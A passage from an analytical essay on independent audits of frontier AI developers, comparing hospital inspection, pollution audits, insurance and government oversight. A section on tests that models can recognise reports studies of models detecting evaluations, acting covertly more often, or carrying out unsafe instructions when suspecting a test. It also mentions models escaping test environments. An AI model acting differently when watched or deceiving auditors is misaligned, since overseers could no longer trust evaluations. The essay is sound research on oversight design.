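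Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that officials could write standards that improve on current practice. His *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares California's disclosure law to a rule that made Walmart publish its accounts but provided no auditors. Within a day of OpenAI releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex, a campaign group accused the company of breaking that law. No trusted body could settle the question, so people argued about it online.

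Ball advises AVERI without pay, owns a small share of an AI insurance start-up and has ties to Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says verifiers should test models by their own methods as well as check whether companies keep their promises. It proposes making verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms, where companies would gain legal clarity and easier access to insurance.

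Several states have taken up the idea. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Virginia is studying the model. Sources disagree about California's SB 813. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state enacted a voluntary scheme in September 2026, while AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill, which offered developers protection from lawsuits, failed.

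The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one, much as American hospitals can leave a strict accreditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licences of verifiers that fail to achieve the required outcomes. They accept that the government would need technical expertise and that its threat to act would have to be credible.

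The threat of losing a licence works better for common harms than for rare ones. If a licensed regulator let road deaths rise, the government would soon notice. But if a lenient AI verifier tolerated a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance that nothing happened in ten years and the verifier kept its licence. For rare catastrophes, a government would have to judge verifiers by how well they did their work, because the outcomes would come too late.

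Another answer to the objection is to stop developers from choosing and paying their verifiers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on this question took place in Gujarat, India, where many industrial plants must submit a yearly pollution audit. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid.

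Under the existing system, plants hired their own auditors. The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

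The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
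- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often giving values just below it. Under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the result.

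Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) less than the other plants'. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was only slightly over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear the result. The White House accord includes no penalties,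 so honest audits alone might change behaviour less.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could take both the central fund's fee and a bribe. The experiment therefore does not show that a central fund would work by itself.

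Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because an engineer can return to the same outlet with the same equipment and take another reading. A second AI auditor could similarly repeat a test of a model's hacking skills, but would find it harder to confirm a colleague's judgement that managers discourage staff from raising concerns.

### A central fund for AI audits

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. The law would require developers to pay into a fund, and an independent administrator would choose, assign and pay the auditors. Neither developers nor auditors would help run the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating audits and investigating incidents, and no developer could veto use of the reserve.

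Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies set up a fund, starting with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would be quicker because it needs no legislation, but companies that disliked the results could stop contributing. According to Fathom, Anthropic has called for pooled funding and safeguards against developers seeking out lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let each developer hire its own auditor.

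Developers could easily afford audit fees. Ball estimates that public companies pay less than 0.1% of their revenue for financial audits. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 0.1% would be $50 million, many times the likely cost of even the most thorough AI audit.

Repeat checks on AI auditors would need a different design from those in Gujarat. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings and the engineers independently had a 20% chance of checking each one, they had about an 89% chance of checking at least one. An AI auditor might issue only one report a year, and rechecking one report in five would leave most bad audits unchecked. Repeating a random sample of the tests and interviews in every audit would be better.

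### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their judgement of a company's safety. An insurer that thought a developer had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage would need to charge at least $100 million a year to cover the expected loss. A developer that halved the risk could save $50 million a year, provided the insurer could verify the improvement. An insurer that was too lenient would lose money when the harm occurred, whereas a lenient auditor might lose only its reputation.

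Sceptics doubt that insurers can price catastrophic AI risks. Insurers must be able to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it could be, which is one of the six tests of an insurable risk in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They normally rely on past claims, but nobody has claimed for an AI catastrophe, and the technology changes too fast for old claims to be a good guide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI or whether those customers have safeguards, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

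Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that insurers have priced unfamiliar catastrophes before. In the 1970s, with very little data, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. This was roughly right, whereas a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout adds that insurers can test AI models cheaply, which they could not do with reactors. Even crude premiums based on a company's size would make the company pay more as it took on more risk. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up. One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that reactors change far less from year to year than frontier models do.

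The size of the possible losses may be a harder problem for insurers than pricing the risk. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance for the lawsuits they face. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers, so a single fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. For the largest catastrophes, they suggest government support or a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by the developers, like the one American nuclear operators have. A company could also insure itself through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft do, but the subsidiary would not be an independent check.

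Insurers also profit from reducing payouts, which does not always reduce harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might be evidence of negligence. Trout accepts that only disclosure rules and clearer liability laws would prevent this. Insurers would still need skilled people to examine developers, so compulsory insurance would change whom auditors work for without removing the need for them.

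### Government inspectors

Some tests may require government involvement, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits would probably require it, both for access to secret information and for enforcement. The United States and China might one day use such audits to verify compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

Ball objects that governments struggle to recruit experts and to buy and use technology. An experienced AI researcher can earn far more at a developer than in public service. But the size of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a government can recruit enough people for a limited set of tests. A government that only licensed private verifiers would still need some experts to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

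Government inspectors avoid the commercial conflict of interest but may have a political one. English hospital regulators described pressure from ministers before an election, and an American government that sees AI as a race with China may not welcome findings that would slow American companies. This is one reason to give several governments a say in who oversees the auditors.

### Internal audit

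The accord requires an internal team that reports to a committee of the board. This team has advantages over any outsider because it is there all year, knows which records exist and can look into a problem on the day it appears. The company also has less reason to withhold secrets from its own staff.

An AI developer employs its internal audit team, sets the team's pay and can move its members to other jobs. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. Having the team report to the board instead of to managers would help, as long as the directors want to hear bad news.

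An internal team would provide continuous coverage, and it is more useful if an outside auditor checks its work, because others then have a reason to believe its results. The auditor could repeat some of the team's tests, read the reports it sent to the board, compare drafts to see whether managers had softened them, and ask what happened to the team's recommendations.

### The shortage of auditors

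Outside auditors, insurers and governments would all recruit from the same few hundred full-time specialists, and independence rules would reduce that number further. Many experts own shares in the companies they would examine, so Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them contribute if they disclosed their holdings. In other industries, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each.

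The specialists also tend to know one another. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that describes evaluators and developers' staff as sharing an outlook, which could lead both groups to overlook the same risks. If only two or three AI auditors could do a given job and they all thought alike, assigning them at random would help less than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year.

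Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to find more auditors. Large audit firms could work with small technical groups, with one lead auditor responsible for the result. Academics and graduate students could train as part-time auditors. The law could protect auditors who act in good faith, since a small non-profit might otherwise refuse to examine a company that could sue it. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing auditors' skills by slipping simulated cases into their normal work, as some forensic laboratories do.

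The number of people required depends mainly on the level of assurance. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, auditing the six companies once a year would occupy 30 full-time staff, a tenth of a workforce of 300. If continuous AAL-3 audits needed 30 people at each company, they would occupy 180, leaving 120 to audit every other developer and do all the testing that specialists do now.

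## What the hospital cases share, and how far they apply to AI developers

There are too few specialists to check everything an AI developer does. The six hospital cases give some guidance on where they should look.

| Case | What inspectors examined | What they lacked | Main reason they missed the harm | Who or what exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English star ratings, 2001–05 | Waiting times and other figures, many from the trusts themselves | Routine checks of the data; measures of clinical quality | Gaming | Spot checks by public auditors; whistleblowers; a parliamentary committee |
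| Mid Staffordshire | The board's declarations and supporting documents | Knowledge of conditions on the wards | Inspection on paper | Death-rate alerts; patients' families |
| Morecambe Bay | Summaries of incidents; the trust's assurances | A proper investigation of the incidents; the Fielding Report | Each body relied on the others | A bereaved father; an inquest |
| Whorlton Hall | Records, premises and staff who knew they were being watched | Private accounts from patients; the accusations in an unpublished draft | Concealment by staff | An undercover reporter |
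| US accreditation | Facilities and procedures, during short visits | A view of ordinary weeks; results for patients | Too little seen in one visit, perhaps made worse by a conflict of interest | State inspectors who checked again; a newspaper |
| CQC risk scores and ratings | About 150 indicators; later, more remote data | A valid measure of risk; knowledge of each service | Poor data and lost expertise | Researchers who compared scores with ratings; independent reviews |

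In all six cases, someone other than the routine inspectors exposed the problem. That alone proves little, because it would be true of any set of cases in which inspectors had missed the harm. Who exposed the problem is more informative. Some, such as the families, the whistleblowers and the reporter, had seen the care themselves or lived with its consequences. The state inspectors and the academic researchers instead checked an earlier result in which they had no stake.

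Regulators often had a warning long before the scandal. At Mid Staffordshire, the Healthcare Commission knew of a "damning" outside audit about 19 months before it began to investigate. The CQC knew about the five maternity incidents at Morecambe Bay roughly two years before the inquest, and it had patients' accusations of bullying at Whorlton Hall almost four years before the BBC's broadcast. The outsiders added some new evidence and made the existing evidence impossible to ignore. An AI auditor should ask what warnings a company has already received and what it did about them.

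### Different failures need different remedies

A remedy that works for one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Example | What could help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A board that has never counted its drug errors | Better measurement and advice | Harsher penalties |
| Gaming | An eye clinic that cancelled follow-up appointments to see new patients on time | Checking whether patients benefited | Auditing the waiting times, which were accurate |
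| Concealment | Carers who behaved well in front of visitors | Private interviews; observers whom staff do not recognise | More visits of the same kind |
| Divided duty | Five bodies that reassured one another about Morecambe Bay | One body that must reach its own conclusion | A sixth body |
| Conflict of interest | Accreditors that sell advice to hospitals they inspect | Someone else choosing and paying the inspector | More training for inspectors |
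| Lack of skill | Generalists inspecting specialist care | Specialists on every team | Greater independence |

If a company's tests fail to reveal a dangerous ability, an auditor may not know at first whether the tests were poor or staff chose tests the model would pass. Punishing every failure would be a mistake. Fenney and colleagues cite studies of British health regulators which suggest that penalising organisations for being open about their risks makes them less open. Australian health regulators sometimes accept a written declaration from a provider, but they verify it and can penalise the provider if it is misleading. AI auditors could similarly treat a weakness that a company discloses more leniently than one it hides.

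### Published comparisons with other industries

Researchers have compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance more often than with hospital inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Critics object that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI advances faster, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that these differences mainly count against copying a nuclear institution directly. A cautionary lesson requires less similarity, and it can be useful to work out why a policy that succeeded elsewhere would fail for AI.

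By this argument, the hospital cases are more useful as warnings than as a blueprint for auditing AI developers. Managers in any large organisation can probably satisfy an inspector with an action plan, but the advice that regulators should watch death rates applies only where deaths occur and can be counted.

American hospitals have outside checks, and accreditors still miss serious deficiencies. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that AI should have outside oversight because aviation, medicines and company accounts all have it, but this shows only that outside checks are common.

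Brundage and colleagues make a stronger case by pointing to failures that recur across industries. They see the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. A weakness that appears in hospitals, aviation and auditing is more likely to appear in AI than one found only in maternity units. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) likewise finds no perfect analogue for AI, but recommends learning from the successes and failures of other regulated industries.

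### Why AI developers are easier to audit in some ways

The CQC was responsible for almost 50,000 providers, so it had to choose which to inspect first, and its risk score was a poor guide. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so auditors could examine all six companies in the White House accord every year.

With so few audits, it is also harder to learn whether they work. Researchers used 103 inspections to find that the CQC's score was of little use. At six audits a year, it would take about 17 years to reach 103.

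AI auditors can repeat a test on an identical model. When American state inspectors found a fault that an accreditor had missed, the hospital might have changed between the two visits. Two AI auditors can test the same saved copy, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, their methods must differ. AI auditors can also run a test often enough to find rare failures, whereas a hospital inspector can observe a given night shift only once. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

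Computers can also record every request and action as it happens. Hospital staff write most of their own records, and a crucial chart in the Titcombe case disappeared. Digital logs could show an auditor when a safety alert went off, who opened it and how long they took to respond. But the company decides what to log and how long to keep it, and auditors do not yet have a reliable way to prove that the logs are unaltered.

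### Why they are harder in others

Death rates helped to start the investigation at Mid Staffordshire, but nobody can monitor the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues cite the lesson from aviation that near misses often precede disasters. An auditor could therefore count near misses instead, starting with cases in which a model escaped its test environment. The count would need careful interpretation, since a rise could mean that models had become more dangerous or that the company had become better at noticing near misses.

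Frontier models also change faster than hospitals. What an inspector finds on a ward in spring will usually still be relevant in autumn, because most of the staff and equipment will be the same. An AI developer may have replaced its main model by then.

Expertise is also more concentrated in AI than in medicine. A surgeon from another city can judge a surgical ward without having worked for the hospital, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for or own shares in the companies that build them.

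Some of the companies' secrecy is justified. A full account of how a company guards its models could help someone steal them, and details of a test on biological weapons could help someone make them. But companies can also use these reasons as an excuse to remove embarrassing findings. Someone with access to the full report, but no stake in the company, would have to judge whether each deletion was necessary.

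### Tests that the model can recognise

Unlike a hospital ward, an AI model may itself recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked whether each came from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

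These results measure how well models can recognise a test when asked. It is less clear whether they think about being tested unprompted and then behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use, but Anthropic reported only modest effects on its behaviour.

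*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But suspicion did not affect outcomes consistently. In one task, a model reasoned that it was probably being tested and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

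Vishwarupe and colleagues propose limiting what auditors claim. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, the finding that it can do so stands even if it recognised that it was being tested. A finding that it rarely deceives users is weaker, and a finding that it deceives less often than a safety limit allows could be wrong. In their example, a model deceives in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If the model's awareness of being tested lowers that rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

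They also prove that an average score cannot reveal such a gap between tests and real use, because two models with the same average may behave very differently in the two settings. To measure it, an auditor would have to give the model the same tasks in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one, and report the difference.

### Design choices and their costs

Seven features of a good AI audit follow from the hospital cases. The evidence for them ranges from a randomised experiment to the history of a single hospital.

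Mid Staffordshire passed inspection based on its documents, so AI auditors should observe the work directly. They could pick 20 alarms from a company's monitoring system at random and trace what staff did about each, or sit in on the meeting that decides whether to release a model. The evidence for this approach is moderate. Norwegian patients received faster treatment for sepsis after inspectors examined individual cases, but nobody compared this method with a review of documents. The main drawbacks are the time required and the loss of privacy, since auditors might read users' conversations. People may also behave better when an auditor is in the room.

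English hospitals knew which waiting times counted towards their star ratings and neglected other work. AI auditors should therefore keep some of their tests and questions secret until they use them. The evidence that unpredictable inspections work better is mixed. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen randomly assigned Danish hospitals to accreditation visits with or without notice, and found no difference in how well the hospitals met performance indicators. This is a reason not to rely on surprise visits alone, but they did not test whether hiding what an inspection will cover would help.

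*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete on test scores. Keeping the test questions private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The researchers treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not proof. Changing the questions makes it harder to compare companies with one another and with their own earlier results.

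**Protected channels for staff and users.** Staff or families knew about the harm at Mid Staffordshire, Morecambe Bay and Whorlton Hall before regulators acted on it. AI companies' staff and users should be able to contact the auditor directly, without the company finding out who they are. The evidence for this is consistent across the cases, but it doesn't include a controlled trial. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where safety reporting works only if it is independent and protects people from retaliation. Sorting the reports would take a lot of work. If one user in a million reported a serious concern each month, a product with 500 million users would generate 500 reports, many of them mistaken. Staff could also leak trade secrets through the channel.

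**Using auditors that the company does not choose** has the strongest experimental support, although Duflo and colleagues tested it on pollution audits in India, and only as part of a package of reforms. American hospitals that pay for accreditation do not have clearly higher death rates than those the state inspects, so the benefit for AI might be smaller than it was in India. Paying auditors from a central fund would require an administrator and probably a law.

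Whoever chooses the auditors may have interests too, so an auditor free of the companies' influence can still be subject to the government's. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at an independent centre in the Commerce Department had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

**A duty to share internal reviews.** Morecambe Bay's managers kept the Fielding Report from their board and two regulators for months. An AI company should have to give its auditor every internal safety review, including drafts and reviews that found nothing wrong. The evidence for this duty is weak, because it comes mainly from one hospital, and the regional health authority misread the report even after receiving it. The duty could also make reviews less useful, because staff who know an outsider will read their criticism may soften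 it or give it only in conversation. The company would have less reason to discourage criticism if it faced penalties for withholding a review but not for problems the review disclosed.

**Power to act on interim findings.** In May 2008, Heather Wood warned that Stafford's emergency department was a danger to patients, but her final report did not appear until March 2009. Monitor had the power to intervene in the meantime but waited. An AI auditor that finds a serious danger should be able to tell the board and a regulator at once, and the regulator should be able to restrict the model before the audit is finished. The evidence for this again comes mostly from one case, but the reasoning is simple. A restriction is worth imposing when the chance that the warning is correct exceeds *C* ÷ *L*, where *C* is the cost of the restriction and *L* is the loss it would prevent if the warning is correct.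 For example, a restriction that costs $50 million and could prevent a $1 billion loss is justified if that chance is above 5%.

The drawback is false alarms, which could be expensive for customers as well as the company. But restricting a model will often be less disruptive than closing a hospital department. OpenAI was able to replace its flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one, whereas Wood feared that closing the emergency department would harm patients more than leaving it open.

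An AI auditor's approval should lapse after a fixed period, or sooner if the model or its safeguards change materially. Whorlton Hall was still rated good 20 months after the inspection that produced the rating. Danish hospitals provide some indirect evidence too. *Improvements to hospital care during accreditation process leads to increased outcomes*, published by Becker's ASC, reports that care improved during accreditation and then slipped, though it stayed above its original level. A certificate may therefore reflect a hospital's care when it was near its best.

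An auditor should keep a warning open until someone has checked that the company has fixed the problem, rather than let it expire as an approval would. The Healthcare Commission ignored the critical 2002 review of Mid Staffordshire partly because of its age, yet in 2008 it gave existing warnings less weight because of a pass in 2007. Expiry dates on approvals require more frequent audits. If there are too few auditors to keep up, approvals will lapse at safe companies too, and customers may start to ignore the dates.

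### Inspections that worked

Inquiries give a distorted picture of inspection because they examine its failures. When an inspector finds a dangerous ward and the hospital fixes it, there is usually no scandal and no inquiry.

Suppose there are 100 dangerous hospitals and inspectors find 90 of them in time. The other ten lead to inquiries. Now suppose there are only 20 dangerous hospitals and inspectors find half of them in time. There are again ten inquiries, and they might read much the same, even though inspectors missed a much larger share of the dangerous hospitals in the second case.

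The inquiries can therefore explain how inspectors miss harm, but not how often they miss it or which features distinguish failing hospitals. Mid Staffordshire reassured regulators with action plans, but presumably so did many hospitals that then improved. To find out whether an action plan is a bad sign, someone would have to examine a sample of hospitals that had no scandal. Hatz notes similar limits in the history of nuclear technology, where there are few cases, the records may be biased, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

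Other evidence suggests that some benefits are real. The Danish hospitals kept part of their improvement after accreditation, although *Accreditation and the development of process performance measures*, a Danish thesis, describes existing research as too inconclusive to show whether accreditation works as a framework for improvement. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in AI models that the developers then addressed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues, and no inquiry will examine the harm those tests may have prevented.

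This objection weakens any claim that inspection is useless. It weakens the case for the design choices less, because a known reason that inspections miss harm is worth fixing even if it is uncommon, as long as the fix is not too burdensome.

### The burden of inspection

Heavy inspection can take staff away from the work it is meant to improve. AI developers can easily afford audit fees, but the people who understand a company's safety work have limited time. If an audit took up a fifth of the time of 50 safety researchers for three months, it would use two and a half person-years of work.

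Staff may also learn to satisfy the auditor instead of reducing risk. Fenney and colleagues warn that when organisations have to document their own compliance, they may fall back on checklists and concentrate on risks that are easy to audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI audits in Europe, describes how financial audits can become "ceremonial".

More detailed rules do not reliably make inspections better. Fenney and colleagues cite research from 1995 in which inspectors with too many standards to check picked some and ignored others, and their judgements became less consistent. But vague rules let a weak audit pass as a good one. A reasonable compromise would be to require a few things of every auditor, such as testing the model without its safeguards and interviewing staff in private, and leave the rest to the auditor's judgement. Auditors could also limit the burden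 by relying on records the company already keeps, which are less likely to have been written for an audit.

### When a weak audit is worse than none

A weak audit can do harm if people trust it too much, even though it finds some problems. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines this in software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA for criminal trials. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases, and a published standard sets out how.

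Jin and colleagues studied reports from five laboratories. All five could be read as complying with the standard, but none achieved what it was meant to achieve. For example, laboratories were meant to find out which kinds of samples the software failed on and avoid using it on them. Instead, they avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They could do this because the standard's wording was that they "address" or "consider" certain matters, which took little or no testing. Laboratories can nevertheless cite their compliance to persuade a judge that the evidence is reliable. The laboratories ran the tests themselves, so an outside auditor might have been stricter, but would have had to apply the same vague standard.

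A simple model shows when false reassurance outweighs the benefit. Suppose an audit catches a share *c* of serious problems and the company fixes every one it catches. Suppose also that people who see a clean report become less careful, so that each remaining problem does *k* times as much damage as before. Expected harm changes by a factor of

*k* × (1 − *c*),

and the audit does more harm than good if this is greater than 1. An audit that catches 40% of problems is worse than none if *k* is more than about 1.7. One that catches 90% is worse only if *k* is more than 10. If the company fixes only half of what the weaker audit finds, the threshold falls to 1.25.

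Nobody has measured *k* for AI, but the hospital cases show how it can rise. A hygiene visit to Mid Staffordshire that included no wards helped reassure a council committee that had been worried about dirt. In AI, an audit might lead a customer to give the model access to more sensitive systems, or a government to postpone its own checks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) similarly argues that audits in which outsiders can only question a model and read its answers can create unjustified trust and deter the closer scrutiny that would reveal a problem.

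There is still a case for starting with limited audits, because they give auditors experience and can reveal which records and tests are missing. The danger depends largely on how people use the results, so audit reports should state prominently what the auditors did not examine and whether they could have detected deliberate deception. Other checks should stay in place until the audits have proved reliable. If lawmakers cancelled the compulsory audits in Illinois because the six companies had new auditors, a weak audit would replace a potentially stronger one.
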